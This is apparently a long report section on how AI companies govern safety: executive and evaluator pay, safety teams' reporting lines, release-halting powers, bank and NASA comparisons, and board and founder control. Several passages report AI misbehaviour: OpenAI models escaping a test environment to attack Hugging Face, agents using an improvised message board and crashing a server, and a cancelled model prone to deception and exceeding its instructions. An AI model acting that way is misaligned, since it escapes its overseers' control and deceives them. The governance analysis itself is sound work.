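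Transocean used two measures, the rate of recordable injuries and the potential severity of incidents. An injury rate is usually the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly what 100 full-time staff work in a year. If a company's staff work 40 million hours a year and suffer 160 recordable injuries, the rate is 0.80. Eleven deaths add only 0.055, so a small drop in cuts and sprained ankles is enough to offset them. The rate also excludes the damage to fisheries and beaches. It is a reasonable measure of everyday accidents to staff, but it is almost useless for judging the chance of a blowout.

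A year earlier, the company had withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 after four of its workers died. Its directors could evidently set the formula aside, but they did not do so after the 11 deaths. In general, discretion can correct a bad measure only if directors are willing to use it when the measure favours the executives.

Bonuses for low injury counts also give people a reason to hide injuries. If a whole crew loses its bonus when one member reports a broken finger, the crew may persuade him to keep quiet. The US Government Accountability Office looked for research on this in 2012 and found little, but experts told it that such rewards might discourage reporting. A falling injury count could therefore be as misleading as the error reports from Edmondson's hospital departments.

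More research exists on executive pay tied to environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals. These goals range from carbon emissions to diversity and sometimes include safety, so the studies bear on safety-linked pay only indirectly. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022), found that slightly more than half of the large American companies in the S&P 100 index used such goals to set the chief executive's pay. Most of the goals covered only a narrow part of what matters to employees, customers or neighbours, and outsiders could rarely check whether the executive had earned the money. Bebchuk and Tallarita use the multitask argument to warn that rewarding one measurable social goal can draw attention away from others that matter more. They add that a vague goal gives directors an easy way to pay a chief executive more.

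Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, in *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (2023), report a more favourable result from a much larger sample of listed companies in 21 countries. The share that tied executive pay to environmental, social and governance goals rose from 1 per cent in 2011 to 38 per cent in 2021. Companies that did so tended to improve on some of these goals, including carbon emissions. But a board may add an emissions goal to its bonus plan because it already plans to cut emissions, in which case they would have fallen anyway.

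Defenders of these plans can also reply that leaving out social goals does not solve the multitask problem, because pay tied only to profit and the share price already draws effort away from everything else. That is a fair reply, but it supports reducing the weight on profit at least as much as it supports adding another small goal. Microsoft publishes both the weight and the score, so it discloses more than the companies that Bebchuk and Tallarita criticise for secrecy. Their objection still applies to how Microsoft's directors arrive at the score.

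### Weaker incentives, later pay and cash

Amazon's plan looks closer to what multitask theory recommends. Its senior executives receive most of their pay in shares that vest over several years, and they get no annual bonus for hitting set targets. But the shares still tie their wealth to growth and don't specifically reward safety.

Meta tried a broader goal in 2019, when it began counting progress on "major social issues" towards employees' bonuses. The court cases over Instagram give little sign that Meta put this goal ahead of increasing the time people spend on the app. The goal also could not have had much effect on Mark Zuckerberg, who takes a $1 salary and whose fortune is mainly in Meta shares.

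Deferring pay would let companies take account of harms that appear late. A flaw in software or an AI model may come to light long after the launch that earned someone a bonus. A company can cancel shares it has not yet handed over much more easily than it can recover money an executive has spent. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators from the largest economies agreed that senior bankers should wait at least three years for 40 per cent or more of their variable pay. Microsoft's chief executive already waits three years for his performance shares, but that award depends on revenue growth and how the shares have performed. A safety-based award would hold back part of the pay and cancel it if a serious harm came to light in the meantime.

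Making executives hold more shares is not enough. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied banks in the 2008 crisis and found no evidence that banks did better when their chief executives' interests were closer to shareholders', and some evidence that they did worse. Shareholders can gain from a risky strategy for years, and when it fails, part of the loss falls on other people.

A board can take back large sums from an executive, as Wells Fargo's did twice under heavy pressure from Congress and the public. In September 2016 it cancelled $41 million of unvested shares belonging to John Stumpf, then the chief executive, and the following April it took back another $28 million. The bank did not have to restate its accounts first, which shows that a clawback can cover harm to customers as well as false figures.

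The hard part is deciding what should trigger a pay cut. If it requires proof of misconduct, executives will keep their full pay after most accidents, because most happen without misconduct. If any reported incident is enough, executives have a strong reason to suppress reports. Using an outside body's findings as the trigger partly avoids these problems. If Microsoft had agreed in advance to cut bonuses after a critical report from the Cyber Safety Review Board, the 2024 reduction would not have depended on Nadella's request. The government dismissed that board's members in January 2025, so a company would now have to choose a different outside body.

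Pay also matters for the people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. AI developers pay many of their staff partly in equity, so an evaluator may lose money by recommending a delay. An evaluator with a salary of $300,000 and $1.5 million in shares would lose $150,000, or half a year's salary, if her report stopped a launch and the company's value fell by 10 per cent. Even if she is honest, she may hope that an ambiguous test result means nothing.

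Paying her entirely in cash would remove that conflict. The 2009 agreement on bankers' pay includes a similar principle, that the pay of staff who control risk should not depend on the results of the business they oversee. The cash should probably be a flat salary, because a bonus for each flaw she found would reward trivial findings, and a penalty for each one she missed would encourage her to block everything.

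The main drawback of paying evaluators in cash instead of shares is that it makes them harder to recruit and keep. When an AI company's shares are rising quickly, these evaluators will earn less than colleagues who build the models, and the best ones may move to those jobs. The company could offer evaluators higher salaries or put money for them into a fund that does not hold its own shares. This costs little compared with delaying a model, and a company could start with the small group whose judgement decides whether a launch goes ahead. But an evaluator paid in cash could still face pressure from a manager who wants the launch and sets her salary.

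## Whom safety staff report to and who can stop a release

Paying an evaluator in cash does little good if the manager who wants the launch also decides whether she keeps her job. Suppose she discovers, ten days before a launch, that a new AI model will help users break into computer networks if they phrase the request cleverly. The company's response will depend largely on whom she has to tell.

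### Three places to put safety staff

When a safety employee on the product team finds a flaw, she tells the team's manager. He can have an engineer working on it that afternoon, or he can decide that it is minor and that nobody outside the team needs to know.

If she is on a central safety team, she tells the head of safety, who takes the problem to the executive in charge of research or products. That executive cares less than the product manager about any one launch date, but still has to keep the company's models competitive.

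If safety staff work in a separate function, its head can take a finding straight to the chief executive or the board, so the product manager cannot suppress it. But they might find flaws much later than staff inside the product team would, because product teams have little reason to show unfinished work to people who can only cause them trouble.

| Where safety staff work | Who sets their budget | Who hears bad news first | Who can overrule them |
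|---|---|---|---|
| Inside product teams | Product manager | Product manager | Product manager |
| Central team under a research or product head | Research or product head | Head of safety | Research or product head |
| Separate function | Chief executive or board | Head of the function | Chief executive, or only the board |

Banks commonly combine these arrangements in the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, revised in 2020. The people who make and sell a product are responsible for controlling its risks. Risk specialists set limits, monitor the product teams and challenge them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board. Under the 2020 version, a company can blend the work of the product teams and the risk specialists, but audit must stay independent.

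AI companies often combine designing safeguards with reviewing them, so a safety team may end up advising on whether its own safeguards for a model are good enough. Separating the two jobs costs money, and each group may then assume that another has caught a flaw.

### One release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes in unusual detail how the company decides on a release. Staff test every frontier model it plans to release and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel drawn from different parts of the company. The panel judges whether the model has reached "High" capability, meaning it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, or "Critical" capability, meaning it could create a new kind of threat. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

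Another report describes the safeguards. The panel can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited launch. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. He does not have to wait for the panel, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership also appoints the panel's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and funds safeguards.

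The panel therefore has influence but cannot stop a release. The board can reverse Altman's decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee is led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and OpenAI made it independent of management. It reviewed the launch criteria and test results for an earlier model, o1, but that is much weaker evidence of power than blocking a launch would be.

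The procedure's hardest case so far came in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had Critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company slowed development, expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document, likewise states that the company has treated a model as over a threshold when it could not show otherwise.

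Business Standard (2026) reported that at the start of September Astra became the first OpenAI model to trigger the tougher safeguards. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against hackers and against unauthorised actions by the model, and that it now considered those protections sufficient. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch began with a limited group of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

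A written threshold slowed down an important product, and there is no comparable evidence for most safety policies. The episode is weaker evidence about who holds power at OpenAI, because it would have looked the same from outside if the panel, Altman and the committee had agreed all along.

OpenAI had said it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical capability. Eleven days after the warning about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the update was under way. That summer, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The advisory panel reviews proposed changes to the framework but again can only recommend, so the person who decides on a launch also decides on the rules for launches, unless the board steps in. The companion document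 is harder to weaken quietly. OpenAI wrote it to satisfy Californian and European law, and promises in it to show material changes to the board committee and publish its reasons within 30 days.

In late September OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to complete a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Jackson gives OpenAI credit but thinks no company with money at stake should make such a decision alone. Jackson describes the cancellation as the company's decision and doesn't say whether Jain stopped a launch that Altman wanted or Altman agreed from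 the start. Only a launch stopped against Altman's wishes would show that safety staff can prevail over management.

### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft divide the decision

Nine of the twelve safety frameworks in force in December 2025 included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These commitments are more useful if a named person is responsible for deciding whether the conditions have been met.

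Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied in late 2025, this officer and the chief executive together made the final decision on whether a model had crossed a danger threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer also had to make sure the policy had enough resources, receive staff reports of violations and tell the board about serious ones. The officer had more power than OpenAI's advisory panel, because the policy required the officer's approval as well as the chief executive's.

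However, the officer was not very independent of research. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, so he helped lead the work he had to judge. But a chief executive would find it harder to push aside a co-founder than an ordinary employee. The board's role is less clear. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, its prospectus did not make clear who had the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

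Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, relies on committees. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that comes close to a danger threshold needs a response plan, which one or more councils review and approve. These councils include DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, led by its co-founder Shane Legg, and its Responsibility and Safety Council, which its chief operating officer has co-chaired. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Senior members give a council enough authority to delay a product. But those members also have other responsibilities to the company, and outsiders cannot easily tell who argued for what or who would answer for a bad decision.

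Microsoft organizes security as a mix of embedded staff and a separate function. In 2024 it appointed deputy chief information security officers for its engineering divisions. They work with the engineers who build the products but belong to a council under the company's chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy. Microsoft said that senior executives would review their progress every week and the board every quarter. A deputy who hears about a flaw early can therefore report it to someone other than the head of the division. But Microsoft's announcements focused on oversight and reporting, and a deputy who can report a bad launch to Tsyganskiy may not be able to stop it.

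### Teams without protected standing

Executives can reorganise a safety team quickly if no charter or contract protects it. Since 2020 Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each broken up, shrunk or absorbed at least one such team, usually saying that the work would continue elsewhere.

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team, which was part of its research division. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it, and she left in early December. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then head of AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and had arrived too late for proper review. In February 2021 Google announced that the team would join a larger responsible AI group under another executive, Marian Croak. The next day it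 dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her own correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company. Although the dispute was over a paper rather than a product release, it showed that the division whose technology the team criticised could also remove the team's leaders.

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. The team had about 30 members in 2020, when a reorganisation moved most of them into product teams and left about seven, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. An executive told staff at the time that Microsoft's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. In March 2023, during wider layoffs, Microsoft cut the rest of the team. The company said it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes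 its rules, and had added people doing this work in product teams. But former members of the team said their job had been to turn those rules into designs.

Meta gave a similar explanation in November 2023 when it split up its responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said this would bring them closer to the development of its core products.

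OpenAI has changed its safety structure most often. In May 2024 it dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, after both of the team's leaders left. The company had promised the team a share of its computing power. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026). The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months.

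In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left, and the company placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this. It said the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The Financial Times and OpenAI agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle separate subjects. That may bring more expertise to each subject, but it makes Jain's position more important, because someone has to notice when a model's risks look tolerable separately but alarming together.

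Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, defended the July reorganisation by arguing that safety work should be part of model development and shape important decisions earlier. Ali and colleagues' interviews with responsible AI staff support his argument, since those staff had trouble because product teams consulted them too late. An evaluator who works with the researchers every day can speak up sooner, and they may listen to her because she has helped them before.

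OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also gives Chen some support. Critics of the merger had warned that a safety team inside research would have less leverage to block a product, but about two and a half months after the merger, the company cancelled the model over problems that its safety tests had found. One case cannot settle the matter, especially so soon after the Hugging Face attack and with 42 state attorneys general investigating the company. It doesn't show whether the team could block a release when there is no scandal and the model is selling well, which is when it most needs independence.

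Much of this disagreement comes from treating advice and approval as one job. Advisers benefit from being close to the product, but the person who approves a launch needs distance from it, and above all a budget and a career that do not depend on it. A company can embed most of its safety staff in product teams and still give the final safety judgement to someone outside research. If it moves all of them into product teams and leaves nobody outside to approve their work, the advice improves but launches no longer get an independent check.

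### What banks learned in 2008

Banking offers the best comparative evidence, because many similar companies went through the same crisis with risk officers of very different standing. The best-known study, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), followed more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and scored the strength of each one's risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

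Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days (about 12 days a year). Over the whole period, a higher score in one year tended to be followed by lower tail risk and higher profits relative to assets in the next. Strong risk officers therefore did not seem to make banks less profitable over the long run.

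That study mostly measured status, but Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid looked directly at reporting lines in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). In 2007 and 2008, American banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better returns on equity and smaller share price losses than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Standard measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

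Neither study proves that moving a risk officer up the organisation chart makes a bank safer, because a cautious bank may both choose a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of constant caution but not of changes in caution. For example, a new chief executive who distrusts mortgages may promote the risk officer and sell the mortgages soon afterwards, making it look as if the promotion caused the sale. Aebi and colleagues compared different banks during a single crisis, so their result is more open to the same objection.

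The case of the investment bank Lehman Brothers suggests that a firm's appetite for risk can determine how much influence its risk officer has. Lehman's chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, had doubts about how aggressively the firm was taking on risk. In 2007 Lehman moved her to a job dealing with government regulators, and it went bankrupt the following year, as the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later recounted. Her ability and senior title did little to protect the firm once the people above her wanted to grow faster.

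The findings probably apply less strongly to technology companies, because stopping a bad loan saves the bank's own money, while stopping a dangerous AI model may mainly protect people outside the company. Banks can also estimate their risks in dollars every day, but a safety chief often has to argue from an ambiguous test. Even so, the studies suggest that a strong, separate risk function need not cripple a business. After the crisis, the Federal Reserve required the largest American banks to have their chief risk officer report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A technology company could adopt that rule now, which would give the safety chief a regular way to take bad news to the board when an executive did not want to hear it.

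### NASA's independent technical authority

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 wanted to go further than a second reporting line. Shuttle managers were responsible for schedule and cost, but they could also waive technical requirements, which helped them stay on schedule by letting a flight go ahead when something did not meet the standard.

The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers. Its engineers would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The authority would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This addressed the gradual acceptance of damage that Vaughan had described, because the people who needed to fly would no longer decide what was normal. The board drew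 partly on the US Navy, whose submarine and nuclear reactor programmes had long kept technical approval separate from programme management.

After NASA gave its engineers and safety staff more independence, a review in June 2006 considered whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against it because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the foam endangered the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter in the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Both officials accepted his reasoning about the crew and did not appeal. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but before both shuttle disasters NASA had wrongly taken safe returns after warnings as evidence that the risk was acceptable.

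The safety officials lost the vote, but they had not softened their advice to suit the schedule, and Griffin had to take personal responsibility for the decision. OpenAI's procedure shares some of these features. The company records the advisory panel's reasoning and lets employees request a summary of its recommendations, with limits for sensitive information. The board committee can ask for reports, but overruling the panel does not automatically trigger one. OpenAI could require Altman to send the committee a written explanation before launching any model against the panel's advice. He would still make the decision, but the committee would have time to reverse it.

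## Boards, trusts and founders' control

A written explanation from the chief executive helps a board only if the directors understand it, have time to act on it and are willing to overrule the chief executive. Most directors work part-time and depend on managers for information, so a worrying test result may reach them only after several people who want a product launched have summarised it.

A board can hear from the head of safety without the chief executive in the room, hire its own experts and appoint a few directors who can read a test report and notice what is missing. It can also ask for results weeks before a launch, while plans are still easy to change. Making directors independent is harder, because someone who has never worked for the company may still own its shares, run one of its customers or owe their seat to the chief executive.

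Directors also need a power they would be willing to use. Almost any board can dismiss the chief executive, but few would do so over a single product. A power to delay a release for a month is more credible because it is much less drastic, and OpenAI's directors have tried both dismissal and delay.

### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large American companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware has the most developed law on what directors must monitor. In a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company, the state's Court of Chancery said directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board's attention. Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court explained that a shareholder has to prove that the directors either never set up such a system or consciously ignored its warnings, not just that they were careless.

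*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) involved the first kind of failure. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to pass the reports on. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that only made ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

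Few suits get that far. A shareholder who brings one sues on the company's behalf and usually has to show before any trial that at least half the directors could not fairly decide whether the company should sue. The evidence at that stage is mostly board minutes and similar papers.

In 2022 the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, won a lawsuit over their oversight of cybersecurity. Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network-management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed the update. The complaint alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years before the attack, although it had assigned the subject to committees. The judge considered this poor oversight but not bad faith, partly because the directors had not allowed the company to break the law.

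Delaware judges are much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring lawbreaking than for accepting a business risk. This limits what directors' duty of oversight can do for AI safety while most safety practices remain voluntary. That may change as legislators turn safety frameworks into legal obligations, because a board that ignored breaches of a framework would then be ignoring lawbreaking.

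At large technology companies, these suits do sometimes end in a paid settlement. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors settled one for $190 million on the second day of the trial. Shareholders had accused them of letting Facebook violate a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. The money went to Meta because a suit of this kind compensates the company, not the people it harmed.

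To protect itself from such a suit, a board mainly needs a committee, a regular place for safety on its agenda and minutes showing that it discussed the warnings. These are worth having, and Blue Bell's board lacked them, but the law does not require the committee to have any stop authority.

### Why OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered to hire them, and Satya Nadella later testified that he wanted to stop OpenAI from collapsing, as California Insider reported. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left, according to Stokel-Walker.

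The people involved still disagree about why Altman was dismissed, which he called an incredible betrayal. An independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. However, some of the complaints about Altman's candour were about safety. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified in 2026 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling the board first, California Insider reported. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. She also accused him of telling one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

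This testimony comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Musk owns a rival AI developer, Zilis is his companion, and Murati now runs a competing company. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

The two explanations are also more closely related than they sound. A board that doubts what the chief executive tells it cannot oversee safety, even if it has no concerns about any particular product. If Zilis and Murati are right, the board lacked information about launches well before it acted.

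OpenAI's directors used their strongest power against management's wishes when they dismissed Altman, but the dismissal lasted less than a week. They had the legal authority to remove him but could not run the company without its staff. Employees had a financial reason to want him back, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors also explained very little in public, which gave staff and investors hardly any reason to side with them.

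### OpenAI's power to halt a release

OpenAI's new board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. At first Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony, as The Decoder reported.

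In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 per cent of the corporation and appoints all its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan for about a year and agreed not to oppose it in return for commitments.

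The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee inside the Foundation and confirms that it can require safeguards as well as halt releases. It also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. When deciding such matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

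The committee already had its halting power before the agreement, but the OpenAI Foundation must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes. The power is therefore no longer purely voluntary, though the directors still choose when to use it.

The committee has used at least part of its power. Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, citing confidentiality (O'Brien, 2025). In May 2026, he testified under oath that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and had caused others by requesting more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a review of the restructuring written by lawyers and campaigners who had opposed it.

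Two formal delays are much better evidence than an unused power. But Kolter did not say in his testimony which models were delayed, why or for how long, and there is no public record of the committee refusing a release outright. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked for anything they badly wanted to refuse. When OpenAI later delayed Astra, it cited its Preparedness Framework and did not mention the committee.

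It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's AI agents had been using an improvised message board since 12 May 2026. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a security test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The committee oversees development as well as releases, so it could have demanded safeguards if it had heard about the problem.

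Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Without such staff, a handful of part-time directors would have to supervise thousands of people, mostly using information those people supply. The agreement obliges the company to lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, so OpenAI could fix this without changing its structure. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation, although the nonprofit controls the company and can halt its releases.

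The two boards also have nearly the same members. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director not on the company's board, although he may attend its meetings and see its papers. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards that summer, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

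Directors who sit on both boards must put the mission first whenever safety is at stake, which should in theory limit the harm from the overlap, but someone has to decide which questions count as safety questions. A proposal to spend three more weeks on testing could be treated as a question of safety or of scheduling, and if the directors treat it as scheduling, they can take profit into account. OpenAI has not published a definition of a safety question or the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval.

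Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 made the Foundation's board somewhat more independent. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier AI for the US government. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he sits on its board and the safety committee and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. The agreement required a second director of this kind within a year, and OpenAI met the deadline several weeks early.

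Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and a 15 per cent chance within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. The committee now has more expertise and a member with a public position to defend. But he has one vote on it, and in late 2025 all its members except Kolter also served on the company's board.

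### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders doubted that this would be enough. Anthropic explains that the legal form lets directors balance the public interest against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so a person harmed by an AI model cannot sue them on that ground.

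Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Weinberg, who reported on the plans for Anthropic's listing, writes that the trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares, and that they often attend board meetings. Anthropic announced that the trust had itself chosen a new trustee, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

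When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. The trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the founders have enough votes to choose the other three even if every other shareholder objects. Outside investors therefore cannot stop the founders and the trust when they agree. When they disagree, the trust's directors have a majority on the board.

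The arrangement is better suited to changing the company's direction than to stopping a particular launch. Suppose the trustees learn that Anthropic will release a dangerous model in ten days. They can try to persuade the directors they appointed. If that fails, they have to find replacements, who then have to learn about the model, form a majority and instruct Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, to stop the release. If Amodei refuses, the directors can dismiss him, but many staff are loyal to him and his fellow founders, a problem OpenAI's board also faced when it dismissed its chief executive in 2023. Amodei and the other founders also have just over half the votes.

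The prospectus contains no clear rule giving the board or the trust the final say on dangerous releases. Such a rule would avoid most of these steps. Frazier, the Texas law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen, and also a gamble on the trustees' character. The founders helped choose the first trustees, who may therefore be committed to the mission, reluctant to challenge the founders, or both.

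The trust is not publicly known to have overruled the founders, so there is little evidence of how much protection it gives. Shareholders may now put more pressure on the trust. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public duty could lead some investors to pay less for its shares. If they do, the founders and staff will bear part of the cost, which gives them a reason to interpret the duty narrowly.

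### Founders who can outvote everyone else

Weinberg reports that Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15 per cent of its shares. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have slightly more than half the votes at Alphabet. At both companies, the founders own most of a special class of shares with ten votes each, while publicly traded shares have one vote or none. Neither company has anything like Anthropic's trust. Zuckerberg could remove a Meta director who blocked a launch against his wishes.

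Shareholders can still put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though the votes are usually only advisory. In 2024 a proposal that Meta report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI received about a sixth of the votes. Alphabet's shareholders rejected a similar proposal and another to add AI oversight to a board committee's duties.

These totals understate support among other investors. Suppose a founder casts 60 of every 100 votes against a proposal that gets 17 per cent overall. The proposal then has 17 of the other shareholders' 40 votes, or 42.5 per cent. It would fail even if it had all 40.

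Shareholders who want more safety are mostly a minority even at companies where no founder has a majority of the votes, such as Apple and Amazon. At Apple, a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI received 37.5 per cent of the votes in 2024, but at Amazon a proposal for a board committee on AI received only about a tenth. Large investment funds cast many of these votes and often side with management.

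Supporters of founder control argue that it protects a company from impatient investors. A founder with a majority of the votes can delay a product for a year without fear of losing the job. The founder also bears only part of the financial loss. If the delay lowers the company's value by $1 billion, a founder with 15 per cent of the shares loses $150 million and other shareholders lose $850 million.

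Meta's virtual-reality division shows that a founder's control can protect spending from investor pressure. The division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. In 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner publicly urged Meta to limit spending on the project to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut jobs across the company, but the division lost more the following year. He could have defended an equally expensive safety programme in the same way.

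Critics reply that nobody can correct a founder who makes the wrong choice. Massachusetts alleged in its lawsuit against Meta that several senior executives wanted to keep a ban on Instagram filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, because of the possible harm to girls. According to the complaint, Zuckerberg overruled them in 2020, citing demand for the filters and a lack of evidence of harm. A chief executive without voting control could have made the same decision but, unlike Zuckerberg, would have had to consider whether the board or shareholders might object.

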